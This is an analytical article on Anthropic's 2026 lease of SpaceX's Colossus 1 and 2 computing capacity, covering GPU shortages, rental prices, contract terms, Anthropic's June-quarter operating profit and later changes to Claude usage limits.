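Electricity is scarce because American power generation hardly grew for 15 years. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus it filed in June, puts the growth at 0.1% a year from 2008 to 2023 and under 3% a year since. A 300-megawatt data center also needs its own substations to reduce the voltage from the transmission lines.

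Building a 100-megawatt data center on an empty site takes about two years, according to an industry benchmark that SpaceX cites. SpaceX has an interest in making other builders look slow, but Amodei gave a similar figure of one to two years.

SpaceX often points out that it brought the first part of Colossus 1 online in just 122 days, using the shell of an existing factory. The rest took much longer. Epoch AI has reconstructed the site's history:

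| Date | Estimated power for computing | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 0 MW | Construction began |
| September 2024 | 139 MW | Equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips online |
| February 2025 | 278 MW | 200,000 chips online |
| July 2025 | 340 MW | 30,000 newer chips added |
| September 2025 | 268 MW | Cooling equipment partly replaced |
| November 2025 | 340 MW | Third substation expected to supply the building |
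| February 2026 | 340 MW | New cooling system and substation appeared complete |

Even this unusually fast project took 15 months to reach the size Anthropic rented, and work on its power and cooling continued for months afterward. If Anthropic had started building an identical site on the day it signed with SpaceX, it would have had 139 megawatts in September 2026 and the full capacity in August 2027.

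SpaceXAI also used gas turbines for power in Memphis, and the Southern Environmental Law Center appealed the permit it received for them in July 2025. Morales (2026), in *SpaceXAI says it will remove all 69 of its unpermitted turbine power*, reports that SpaceXAI later said removing 69 unpermitted turbines would take about a year. These turbines were not necessarily at Colossus 1.

The third problem was a shortage of chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, a spring 2026 report on the rental market, describes shortages of advanced processors and the memory they need. Contract prices for some types of memory were on track to reach four to five times their level a year earlier. Server manufacturers then raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some data center operators delayed or abandoned projects. Customers who wanted new installations of Nvidia's latest chips had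 to wait until June or July.

Colossus 1 had none of these problems. Anthropic also already ran Claude on Nvidia GPUs, as well as on Amazon's and Google's chips, so it did not have to adapt its models to unfamiliar hardware. In a May post quoted by Techopedia, Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, wrote that the company would start increasing Claude inference on Colossus "in the next few days".

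Neither company has confirmed that Anthropic had the whole site by the end of May. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic was using it by 1 June, based only on the original announcement. SpaceX's prospectus allowed for capacity to build up through June.

### Could Anthropic have rented 300 megawatts elsewhere?

Anthropic probably could not have found similar capacity elsewhere by June, and certainly not easily. SemiAnalysis reported that customers had already booked all the GPU capacity due to come online before August or September. Half the suppliers it asked for 64 H100 or H200 chips had none left, and Colossus 1 had more than 3,000 times that number.

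Large blocks were especially hard to find at short notice. AI developers usually reserve 50 or 100 megawatts at a time, on contracts of four or five years, often before the data center is ready. Anthropic would have needed three to six such blocks, all empty and ready to use. Existing customers were also keeping their capacity, renewing contracts for chips that were two or three years old, in some cases at the original price.

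SemiAnalysis helps AI companies find GPUs to rent, so it has a commercial interest in the market. It also has first-hand knowledge of what was available, and prices support its account.

In the table below, the one-year contract prices are from SemiAnalysis. The prices for the B200, one of Nvidia's newest chips, are from the venture capitalist Tunguz, who cites an index run by the company Ornn. He also gives the price gap between the B200 and the older H200, which is subtracted to get the H200 price. LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* gives the May figure, which is the weakest in the table because it is for a financial product based on H100 rental prices.

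| Date | Chip | Price per GPU-hour | Type of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | H100 | $1.70 | one-year contract |
| Late January 2026 | H100 | just over $2.00 | one-year contract |
| March 2026 | H100 | $2.35 | one-year contract |
| Early March 2026 | H200 | about $2.03 | Ornn index |
| Early March 2026 | B200 | $2.31 | Ornn index |
| Late April 2026 | H200 | about $3.15 | Ornn index |
| Late April 2026 | B200 | $4.95 | Ornn index |
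| 25 May 2026 | H100 | $2.94 | derivative |

The rental price of the H100, which went on sale in 2022, rose by 38% in about five months, although many people in the industry had expected it to fall as better chips arrived. The B200's price more than doubled in about six weeks, just before Anthropic signed with SpaceX.

Chinese sources reported a smaller rise in H100 rental prices, 20–30% since October, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges*. Posted prices can also differ greatly from what large customers pay. But all these sources agree that old chips were getting more expensive, which is unusual for computer hardware and hard to explain without a shortage.

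Anthropic's problem was finding enough unused chips. High prices alone would not have stopped it, because it could have outbid smaller companies. Even SpaceX could not always deliver within a month. On 5 June it agreed to provide Google with about 110,000 GPUs, half as many as Colossus 1 has, and full delivery was not due until October.

### The chips in Colossus 1

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 can do as much computing as 276,000 H100 chips, and that it cost $12.9 billion to build and equip. Its estimate of the chips is based on a breakdown that Musk published:

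| Chip | Nvidia generation | Number | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Hopper | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| H200 | Hopper | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| GB200 | Blackwell | 30,000 | 76,000 |
| Total | | 230,000 | 276,000 |

The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. Epoch AI counts them as equal because it compares only calculation speed, although the extra memory helps in serving users with long conversations. The GB200 combines newer GPUs with Nvidia's own CPUs and connects them more closely. GB200s make up 13% of the site's GPUs but provide 28% of its computing power.

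A mixture of chips like this is awkward for training one large model. In a typical training run, each chip processes its share of the data, and then all the chips combine their results before the next step. If every chip gets an equal share, the fast ones have to wait for the slow ones.

Suppose a company has 100 new chips that can each do 2.5 units of work a second, and it adds 100 older chips that can each do 1 unit:

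| Total work per second | New chips only | New and older chips |
|---|---|---|
| One training run with equal shares | 250 | 200 |
| Serving separate users | 250 | 350 |

Adding the older chips makes training 20% slower, because all 200 chips work at the older ones' pace. But it lets the company serve 40% more users, since one person's request doesn't have to wait for another's. An older chip handles fewer requests. Engineers can reduce the training slowdown by giving faster chips more of the work, but this makes the software more complicated.

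The older chips also have drawbacks for serving users. SemiAnalysis writes that some of the largest models run best on Nvidia's newest systems, though the H100 can still be among the best value for training. Anthropic has not disclosed which Claude models it runs in Memphis. But it was turning customers away, so slightly inefficient chips in May were more useful to it than waiting until 2027 for ideal ones.

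### Why SpaceX could spare it

Musk said Colossus 1 was available because training had already moved to Colossus 2. In June, *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Ludlow, 2026) gave a less flattering explanation. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said SpaceX had wanted to train its most advanced models across three data center campuses, but had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to the other two.

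They described three problems:

- The other sites were more than 10 miles away, which delayed communication between the chips.
- The network equipment at Colossus 1 was getting old.
- Colossus 1 had a mixture of chips, while the newer sites mostly had Blackwell ones.

A signal takes about 0.08 milliseconds to travel 10 miles through optical fiber, roughly 50 times as long as it takes to cross a large building. Old or slow connections add further delays. These delays can matter in a training run because chips may have to exchange data many times a second. They matter much less to someone using Claude, because an answer already takes seconds and the request can stay within one data center.

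The two explanations are compatible. SpaceX may have moved its training to Colossus 2 partly because it could not make good use of Colossus 1 alongside it. SpaceX did not respond to Ludlow's request for comment.

Some reports went further and described Colossus 1 as unsuitable for training. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used* says in its full headline that the design "couldn't be used to train Grok", but then calls the site "Grok's original AI cluster". In February 2025, Musk's company reported running jobs on more than 150,000 of its GPUs. Seven months later, after the GB200s had arrived, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) still considered it the largest fully operational cluster that could work as a single machine, excluding Google's.

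The mix of GPUs was also only a moderate handicap within Colossus 1. If all 230,000 GPUs worked at the pace of an H100, the site would lose about 17% of its computing power. Combining the site with Colossus 2, where most of the chips were much faster, was a bigger problem. SpaceX could still have used Colossus 1 on its own for smaller training runs or to serve Grok's users, but it evidently did not need the site enough for that. Ludlow reports that the company was not making full use of it.

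Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, took the deal as a sign that Grok was falling behind. In a post quoted by Ji, he argued that a company trying to stay at the frontier does not give up computing capacity. SpaceX told investors that it had enough capacity for its own models and its customers, and that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2.

SpaceX also had a strong financial reason to make the deal. Its AI business lost $2.47 billion from operations in the first quarter of 2026 on revenue of $818 million. At the full rate, Anthropic would pay SpaceX $3.75 billion a quarter, more than four times that revenue. SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public in June, so this was a good time to show investors a large new source of revenue.

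### The price

According to its prospectus, SpaceX charged Anthropic lower fees in May and June 2026. After that, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, along with ordinary processors, storage and networking.

The $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic pays SpaceX covers both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, though many reports wrongly treated it as the price of Colossus 1 alone. Even the first version of the prospectus, which Willison quoted on 20 May, says that Anthropic's agreements cover both sites, and Fortune (2026) reports this correctly. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, wrote that SpaceX had rented out Colossus 1 for that price. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* described the price in terms of Colossus 1's 220,000 GPUs. Saleem (2026), in *SpaceX Rented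 Out Colossus 1 Over Its 'Mish-Mash' Of GPUs*, presented a later $6.3 billion deal as the start of renting out Colossus 2.

The 6 May announcement mentioned only Colossus 1. The agreement disclosed two weeks later was "an expanded deal", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), so the extra GPUs seem to have been added later.

The difference matters a lot for the hourly price. An average month has about 730 hours, so:

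- $1.25 billion ÷ (325,000 GPUs × 730 hours) ≈ $5.27 per GPU-hour.
- $1.25 billion ÷ (220,000 GPUs × 730 hours) ≈ $7.78 per GPU-hour.

Assigning the whole price to Colossus 1 makes each GPU look almost 50% more expensive than it was.

SpaceX did not publish separate prices for the two sites. If Colossus 1 has 230,000 of the GPUs, the other 95,000 are at Colossus 2. The investor newsletter Robonomics calculates the same split in *SpaceX*. Colossus 1's share of the payment would be about $885 million a month if divided by number of GPUs, or about $670 million if divided by computing power, assuming the chips at Colossus 2 are similar to the GB200s in Memphis. At either rate, Anthropic's payments would cover the estimated cost of building and equipping Colossus 1 within 15 to 19 months, although SpaceX also has to pay for electricity and staff.

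### Was $5.27 expensive?

The answer depends mainly on the market price of the newest chips. If all the GPUs at Colossus 2 are Blackwell models, Anthropic rented 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 125,000 Blackwell GPUs. The table estimates what the same mixture would have cost at two sets of market prices:

| | H100 | H200 | Blackwell | Average for the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the B200 price from late April | $2.35 | $3.15 | $4.95 | $3.47 |
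| Using CoreWeave's list price for the GB200 | $2.35 | $3.15 | $10.50 | $5.61 |

Anthropic paid about 50% more than the first average and slightly less than the second. The first is probably somewhat too low, because GB200 systems are more capable than ordinary B200 servers and prices were still rising. The second is probably too high, since large customers rarely pay list prices. A reader of Robonomics points out that CoreWeave's revenue per gigawatt would be far higher if its customers did.

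The deal also appears expensive relative to the electrical power it provided. Robonomics estimates that Anthropic's 325,000 GPUs need about 590 megawatts, while Epoch AI's estimates for the same kinds of chips imply about 540 megawatts. Anthropic was therefore paying $25–28 billion a year per gigawatt, roughly twice the $10–15 billion that Amodei gave as the usual cost.

Google agreed to pay SpaceX an even higher rate of $11.46 per GPU-hour, or $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs. Google probably got only the newest chips, so its price is not directly comparable with Anthropic's average. If Anthropic paid Google's rate for its 95,000 GPUs at Colossus 2, it paid only about $2.71 per GPU-hour for Colossus 1, close to the market price of an H100. But Google signed a month later and reportedly owns about 6% of SpaceX, so its price may not reflect the market.

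Anthropic most likely paid well above the long-term contract rate, but not an unreasonable amount for so much capacity that it could use immediately. It was earning several dollars for each dollar it spent on serving customers, so even a 50% premium would have left room for a profit.

### The 90-day exit

Bloomberg's total of nearly $45 billion assumes that the agreements run until May 2029, but according to the first version of the prospectus, either side could end them at any time with 90 days' notice. The June version added that neither could do so in the first three months.

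Anthropic was therefore committed for only about six months. At the full monthly price, six months would cost $7.5 billion, about a sixth of the reported total. The lower fees in May and June reduce that commitment further.

Musk wrote in a 28 May post that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the lease's short term, according to The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*. He promised not to leave Anthropic "hanging", but added that SpaceX might need the computing back if computing became very scarce.

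According to The Standard, Musk described the agreement as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice "thereafter", terms that would guarantee Anthropic about nine months. Under the terms in SpaceX's prospectus, either side can give notice after three months, so Anthropic is guaranteed only about six. The prospectus is the more reliable source because SpaceX is legally responsible for its accuracy.

SpaceX also told the US securities regulator that it had negotiated for the exit clause to keep its flexibility. The regulator had asked whether SpaceX should publish the contracts in full, which it would have to do if its business depended substantially on them. In its reply of 1 June, quoted in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX argued that it did not depend on them, partly because either side could leave. It added that it could "easily" find other customers because frontier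 AI computing was in short supply.

This argument helped SpaceX keep the contracts private, so the company had a reason to stress the exit clause. But the explanation is plausible, because rental prices were rising quickly and a short contract would let SpaceX take the site back or charge more later. Anthropic has not publicly said who asked for what.

One advantage of the short term was that Anthropic, which feared long, fixed bills, could leave the agreement after about six months. The earliest it could leave was early November 2026, shortly before Amazon was due to have delivered nearly 1 gigawatt of capacity. If Amazon delivered on time and Anthropic's growth had slowed by then, Anthropic could do without Colossus 1.

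The clause was a serious risk if growth had not slowed. SpaceX could withdraw 325,000 GPUs with three months' notice, and Anthropic would have to replace them in a market where suppliers were selling capacity several months ahead. By October, the two companies had amended the agreements to postpone the earliest possible exit to 2027.

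## How did Anthropic reach its first operating profit while short of computing?

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the June quarter of 2026 because its revenue grew much faster than its costs. Revenue more than doubled from the previous quarter, while compute spending rose by only two-thirds, partly because Anthropic could not get more chips in time. SpaceX's reduced fees in May and June may also have helped, but neither company has published them.

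### The forecast

The Wall Street Journal reported on 20 May that Anthropic expected its first operating profit, $559 million, in the June quarter. Anthropic had given the figures to investors during a funding round, according to *Anthropic's first profitable quarter came with a $66.3bn net loss* (Rijo, 2026). Rijo found no account of the Journal's article that quoted an executive. Almost six weeks of the quarter remained, so the figure was partly a guess.

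According to Quartz, the Journal also reported that Anthropic had spent 71 cents of every dollar of revenue on computing in the March quarter and would spend 56 cents in the June quarter. It warned that the company might not stay profitable for the full year because it planned to spend more on computing.

The profit forecast subtracted the cost of training models but not stock-based pay, the shares that employees receive as part of their pay package. Issuing these shares uses no cash, but it leaves existing shareholders owning a smaller part of the company.

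### The filed result

| June quarter of 2026 | Forecast in May | Filed in October and November |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.9 billion | $11.56 billion |
| Compute | about $6.1 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Compute per dollar of revenue | 56 cents | 48 cents |
| Operating profit, with stock-based pay as a cost | not reported | $974 million |
| Operating profit, without stock-based pay | $559 million | about $2.2 billion |

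Anthropic's adjusted operating profit, which leaves out stock-based pay and some charitable donations, was about $2.2 billion, or 19% of revenue, according to Nolan. That is roughly four times the $559 million forecast. Adjusted profit is the closest match to the forecast, which also excludes stock-based pay. Most reports instead compare the forecast with the $974 million operating profit, which understates how far Anthropic beat it because the $974 million counts stock-based pay as a cost.

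Higher revenue explains about $0.7 billion of the difference and lower compute spending about $0.5 billion. Anthropic may have spent less on compute than it expected because some capacity arrived late, or because prices were lower.

Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of the year. Subtracting the June quarter's profit leaves a loss of about $1.67 billion for the March quarter, so the operating result improved by $2.64 billion in three months:

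| | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.73 billion | $11.56 billion | 144% |
| Compute | about $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | about 66% |
| All other operating costs | about $3.1 billion | about $5.0 billion | about 64% |
| Operating result | –$1.67 billion | +$0.97 billion | |

Compute accounts for only about half of the improvement in the margin. Other costs, such as salaries, stock-based pay and marketing, fell from about 64 to 44 cents per dollar of revenue. If either compute costs or these other costs had grown as fast as revenue, Anthropic would have made an operating loss of about $1.5 billion.

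Anthropic's compute costs per dollar of revenue began falling well before the shortage. In the first quarter of 2025, the company spent $2.51 on compute for each dollar of revenue, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

### Why the net loss was $80.7 billion

Most of the loss came from Anthropic's convertible notes, which are loans that investors can turn into shares. When the notes rise in value, the company records the investors' gain as a charge, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. For example, suppose a company worth $100 billion borrows $1 billion, and the lender may exchange the loan for 1% of the company. If the company's value rises to $300 billion, the note is worth $3 billion, and the company has to record a $2 billion loss.

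Anthropic's value rose very quickly in early 2026, so these losses were huge:

| First half of 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Operating loss | –$0.7 billion |
| Revaluation of convertible notes and similar instruments | –$72.4 billion |
| Revaluation of agreements to sell notes | –$8.8 billion |
| Other items | about +$1.1 billion |
| Net loss | –$80.7 billion |

The $1.1 billion is what remains after subtracting the other lines, and is probably mostly interest on Anthropic's cash. In the June quarter alone, Anthropic had a net loss of $66.3 billion despite the operating profit.

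The underlying loss of about $8.4 billion given in some reports is misleading because it excludes only the $72.4 billion, and most of the remainder is also a revaluation.

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is profitable and that investors have in effect already converted the notes into shares. If they do convert them, Anthropic won't have to repay the notes, but its other shareholders will own less of the company. He also points out that Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half. That shows Anthropic could pay its running costs, but cash flow can overstate profit because it leaves out stock-based pay and includes customers' advance payments.

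### How a shortage can raise profit

An AI company that can't buy enough chips loses sales, which reduces its profit. But it also spends less on research than it would like, which increases its profit in the short term. The second effect can be larger if the company uses most of its compute for research, as Anthropic does.

Suppose a company rents 100 chips for $1 each. It uses 20 to serve customers, who pay $140 in total, and 80 for research. Demand then doubles. The table compares what happens if the company can rent twice as many chips with what happens if it can't rent any more:

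| | At first | Chips double | No new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips serving customers | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Chips for research | 80 | 160 | 60 |
| Revenue | $140 | $280 | $280 |
| Compute bill | $100 | $200 | $100 |
| Left after compute | $40 | $80 | $180 |
| Compute per dollar of revenue | 71 cents | 71 cents | 36 cents |

Without new chips, the company has to take 20 chips from research. This leaves it with more than twice as much money as it would have if chips were plentiful, but its next model may be worse. The example assumes that the company serves all the new demand, whereas Anthropic couldn't serve all of its own and gave up profitable sales.

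Anthropic was between these two cases, since its compute spending rose by about $2.2 billion from the March quarter to the June quarter. SpaceX's accounts, discussed below, suggest that about $1.5 billion of the increase went to SpaceX. If so, Anthropic's spending with all its other suppliers rose by only about 20% while its revenue grew by 144%. A large part of the revenue growth also came before Colossus 1 could have contributed much, since run-rate revenue passed $47 billion in May.

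According to the economist DeLong, the analysis firm SemiAnalysis argues that scarcity also helps because, when several AI companies are short of capacity, they can charge based on what the work is worth to the customer instead of competing prices down towards cost. SemiAnalysis therefore expected Anthropic's profit to rise quickly with revenue. In July, its *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) credited the company's pricing power and gross margins. SemiAnalysis sells the financial model behind these forecasts.

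### Cheaper serving, prices and customer mix

If the shortage had raised profit only by holding back research, the cost of serving customers would have stayed the same per dollar of revenue. In fact, it fell sharply. The table divides the compute figures from Kahn and the filings by revenue:

| Compute per dollar of revenue | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | $0.88 | $0.15 | $0.73 |
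| Research and everything else | $1.12 | $0.40 | $0.72 |
| Total | $2.00 | $0.55 | $1.45 |

About half of the fall over the year therefore came from serving customers more profitably, and the other half from research compute growing more slowly than revenue. This split isn't available for the March and June quarters separately, so the shortage may have mattered more in the spring than these figures show.

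Serving can become more profitable in several ways:

- **Lower cost per token.** Better caching and newer chips let a company produce more text for the same money. Anthropic's software for distributing work among chips also helps keep costs down, Forlini reports. These gains would have come without a shortage.
- **Higher prices.** Anthropic began moving large business customers to full API prices before the surge, but a company with spare capacity might have had to keep offering discounts.
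- **A better mix of customers.** The restrictions of March and April held back subscribers but not API customers. The very heavy user in the earlier example pays $200 for work that would cost an API customer about $3,300. Moving that capacity to API customers would bring in about 16 times as much revenue.

The shortage probably contributed to the last two, so they aren't fully separate explanations. Anthropic hasn't published enough to show how much each one added.

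Prices fell after June. Lower prices for new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. Compute costs rose again, to about 58 cents per dollar of revenue, as Anthropic bought much more capacity. Both changes would be expected if scarcity had been raising the margin, though stronger competition could also explain the price cuts.

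Outside estimates of Anthropic's margin differ widely because they count different costs. PitchBook (2026) estimated a gross margin of about 44% for the June quarter. This subtracts the forecast 56 cents of compute per dollar of revenue, so it apparently counts research compute as a cost. *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears* (Dina, 2026) reports an 80% margin that excludes training costs. The 80% figure is the better guide to whether selling Claude is profitable, and the 44% figure is the better guide to whether those sales also cover the cost of developing the next model.

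### Zitron's objections

The technology writer Ed Zitron attacked the forecast the day after it appeared, in *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle* (Zitron, 2026). He argued that Anthropic's costs rise in line with its revenue and that the June quarter looked different only because of SpaceX's reduced fees. He also thought Anthropic had leaked the figures to help its fundraising. The timing suited the company, but any of the investors who received the figures could have passed them on.

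Several of his other objections have not held up well against the filings:

- He doubted that Anthropic could have made serving customers profitable within six months. The filed figures show that customers already paid slightly more than it cost to serve them in early 2025, and several times as much in 2026.
- He suggested that Anthropic might be counting prepaid tokens as revenue before customers used them. Accounting rules generally don't allow this. Prepayments increase a company's cash at once, but it can normally book the revenue only as customers use the service.
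- He couldn't reconcile the revenue figures with a March court filing in which Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, put revenue to date at more than $5 billion. But the filed revenue for 2023, 2024 and 2025 adds up to $5.01 billion. Rao was probably counting only up to the end of 2025.

Zitron also guessed that Anthropic had cut back on training to free up chips for customers. This is more plausible and close to the explanation above. If he is right, the profit was still real, but Anthropic earned some of it by delaying research.

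Anthropic's figures for 2026 are still unaudited, as Rijo notes.

### Did SpaceX's reduced fees create the profit?

SpaceX's prospectus states that Anthropic would pay a reduced fee in May and June, while capacity was being added. Two months at the full price of $1.25 billion a month would have cost $2.5 billion, so the discount would have exceeded the $974 million profit only if SpaceX charged less than about $1.53 billion for the two months.

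The amount was probably very close to that. SpaceX's report for the June quarter lists an unnamed "Customer B" that provided 19.5% of its revenue, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Bloomberg reported in October that this customer was Anthropic. SpaceX's total revenue was $7.81 billion, according to Webrazzi's *SpaceX'in geliri Anthropic ve Google anlaşmalarıyla yüzde 92 arttı* (2026), so Anthropic's share would be about $1.52 billion. That is $0.98 billion less than two months at full price, a difference almost exactly the size of Anthropic's profit.

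But much of that difference may not be a discount at all. A customer who gets half the chips and pays half the price has not received a favour. What matters is how much capacity Anthropic had during those weeks:

| Capacity Anthropic had | Full price for that capacity | Discount | Profit without the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything from 1 May | $2.50 billion | $0.98 billion | about zero |
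| Everything from 6 May, the day of the announcement | $2.30 billion | $0.77 billion | $0.20 billion |
| Half of it, on average, over the two months | $1.25 billion | none | $0.97 billion |

The top row is unrealistic, because the companies had not yet announced the deal on 1 May and SpaceX added capacity gradually. If Anthropic had an average of 61% or less of the full capacity, it paid at least the normal rate. A large discount would also have been odd for SpaceX, which wanted to show high revenue before its own share sale.

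Zitron also asked how profit could rise when Anthropic had just loosened its usage limits. Anthropic pays SpaceX by the month, not by the token, so heavier use of chips it has already rented adds little to its bill.

His objection was stronger against the forecast than against the result. The table's worst case, a discount of $0.98 billion, would have exceeded the $559 million profit that Anthropic expected. But the result on roughly the same measure was $2.2 billion, so about $1.2 billion would remain without the discount. Compute costs would have been about 57 cents per dollar of revenue, still well below 71 cents. The reduced fees may have decided whether Anthropic made an operating profit under standard accounting rules, but they can't explain most of the improvement since the March quarter.

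### Do accounting rules spread the cost?

The reduced fees for SpaceX's computing in May and June might barely have lowered Anthropic's reported costs. Under US accounting rules, a company that rents an office with two free months at the start normally spreads the total rent evenly over the lease, and Anthropic may have treated the SpaceX deal the same way.

If SpaceX charged $1.5 billion in total for the first two months and $1.25 billion a month for the next four, until the earliest date either side could leave, the total would be $6.5 billion. Spread evenly over those six months, the cost would be about $1.08 billion a month, and Anthropic would have booked about $2.2 billion for May and June. Spread over the full three years, the cost for those two months would be over $2.4 billion. In either case, the $974 million would already include most of the full price, and Zitron's objection would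 fail.

However, it's unclear whether this treatment applies. An agreement usually counts as a lease if the customer controls specific equipment. Anthropic's use of the whole of Colossus 1 suggests a lease, but SpaceX owns and runs the machines and calls the deal a cloud service. Customers normally book the cost of a service as they receive it. If the fees rose only because SpaceX delivered more GPUs, it would have been correct for Anthropic to book less in May and June than in later months.

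SpaceX's accounts weakly support this second possibility. If SpaceX had spread its income evenly from the start of May, Customer B should have brought in well over $2 billion, instead of $1.5 billion. But Anthropic doesn't have to book its costs the way SpaceX books its revenue.

Cape Fear Advisors points out that Anthropic's October filing doesn't include the fees for the months when capacity was being added. Settling the dispute would require those fees, the number of GPUs in use each week and the amount Anthropic booked for SpaceX in the June quarter.

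### Was the June quarter typical?

After reading the S-1, Zitron made a broader argument that does not depend on the fees. He wrote in *Exit Liquidity* (2026) that the company about to sell its shares was very different from the one in the June-quarter accounts, because Anthropic had since taken on more than $430 billion of obligations it could not cancel. He quoted the economist Paul Kedrosky, who also thought the accounts showed the business at its best, before it became much more expensive to run.

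A better objection is that if a shortage of chips held down Anthropic's spending in the spring, its profit was bound to come under pressure once it could buy more. The company returned to an operating loss in the September quarter, losing $567 million. That brought its operating loss for the first nine months to $1.26 billion, so it would need an even larger profit in the last quarter to avoid the full-year loss that investors heard about in May.

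## Did the SpaceX capacity end the shortage, and at what cost?

The SpaceX capacity eased Anthropic's shortage but did not end it. Subscribers could use Claude Code more after May, but in August Anthropic warned that capacity might be tight again, and in September it took back half of a temporary increase in weekly limits. By October it had agreed to rent far more capacity from SpaceX. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the September quarter, which contributed to its return to an operating loss.

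### What subscribers got

Anthropic permanently doubled the five-hour limits on 6 May. A week later it raised the weekly limits by 50%, but only temporarily. The weekly increase applied to Claude Code and not to the Claude chat apps, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026). It was due to end on 13 July. Anthropic extended it to 19 July, then 19 August, then 31 August, according to Vonk's *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31* (2026).

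When Anthropic announced the 31 August date, it said it hoped to make the increase permanent, but that strong demand might make capacity tight in the coming weeks. Vonk argues that a temporary offer suits a company unsure of its supply, because it would have to keep a permanent promise even on its busiest day.

On 29 August, Anthropic decided to keep half of the increase. From 14 September, weekly limits would be 25% above the old standard. Anthropic said this "works out to a 17% reduction" from the level at the time. Reece (2026), who quotes the statement in full, had to read it several times to see that it was bad news. *The Raise That Is a Cut* (paddo, 2026) sets the old limit at 100 to show that both percentages are correct. The table does the same for both kinds of limit.

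| Claude Code on Pro and Max | Five-hour limit | Weekly limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before 6 May | 100, less at peak hours | 100 |
| 6–12 May | 200 | 100 |
| 13 May–13 September | 200 | 150 |
| From 14 September | 200 | 125 |
| From 30 October, verified accounts on the $200 plan | none | 125 |

Heavy users therefore got 25% more per week, but they could also run out sooner. A subscriber whose old weekly limit equaled ten full five-hour allowances would now get the equivalent of 12.5. Because each five-hour allowance has doubled, 6.25 full sessions would use up the new weekly limit.

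The last row of the table reflects a change on 30 October, when Anthropic renamed the $200 Max plan to "Ultra" and removed its five-hour limit. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026), weekly limits and prices stayed the same, and some newer accounts kept the five-hour limit until Anthropic had checked them for fraud and abuse. Pro and the $100 Max plan kept their five-hour limits.

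Ultra costs ten times as much as Pro and, according to *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制* (林, 2026), has ten times the weekly allowance. Its subscribers get no more use per dollar, but they can now use a week's allowance in a day or two. Anthropic probably would not have allowed this if its systems were still as overloaded at peak hours as they were in March.

Competition was probably another reason. The day before, OpenAI had doubled the usage limits on several of its plans, 凤凰网's *Claude官宣取消5小时限额！ChatGPT负责人：最好宣布28天重置期* (2026) reports.

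Anthropic was still rationing usage in other ways. Ultra subscribers have a separate weekly cap on Fable, a class of model above Opus. The cap may reflect scarce chips, the cost of running the model, or both.

It is harder to tell whether the service became more reliable. The uptime figures to 10 June show no clear improvement, but they cover only five weeks after the SpaceX deal.

### How much of the improvement came from Colossus 1?

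SpaceX probably supplied most of the computing that Anthropic added over the summer, though only part of it was at Colossus 1. The best evidence is in the two companies' accounts. Cape Fear Advisors reports that 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue came from a client listed as Customer B. That is about $5.03 billion, or $1.68 billion a month. Bloomberg has identified Customer B as Anthropic, but SpaceX has not.

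If Bloomberg is right, Anthropic's spending changed like this:

| | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | about $1.5 billion | about $5.0 billion | $3.5 billion |
| All other compute | about $4.0 billion | about $4.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Total | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion | $4.3 billion |

SpaceX accounts for about four-fifths of the increase in spending but a smaller share of the added capacity, because short-term compute costs more. Even if SpaceX charged twice as much as other suppliers for the same computing, it would have provided over two-thirds of the added capacity.

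Colossus 1 was probably worth $2.0–2.7 billion a quarter at the June price, based on the estimates in the section on the original deal. That is about half of what Anthropic paid SpaceX in the September quarter, or slightly less. The rest paid for Colossus 2 and any other capacity Anthropic had added since June.

These figures don't show which customers benefited. Anthropic directly credited SpaceX only for the increases of 6 May, not for the higher weekly limits that followed. Other suppliers were also due to add capacity that spring.

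### How the SpaceX agreements grew

Between May and October, Anthropic signed and amended several agreements with SpaceX. Cape Fear Advisors compares the terms in SpaceX's June prospectus with those in Anthropic's October filing:

| | June | October |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price at full capacity | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion |
| Total if the agreements run to the end | about $45 billion | up to $120.5 billion |
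| End date | May 2029 | some time in 2029 |
| Earliest either side can give notice | after three months | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

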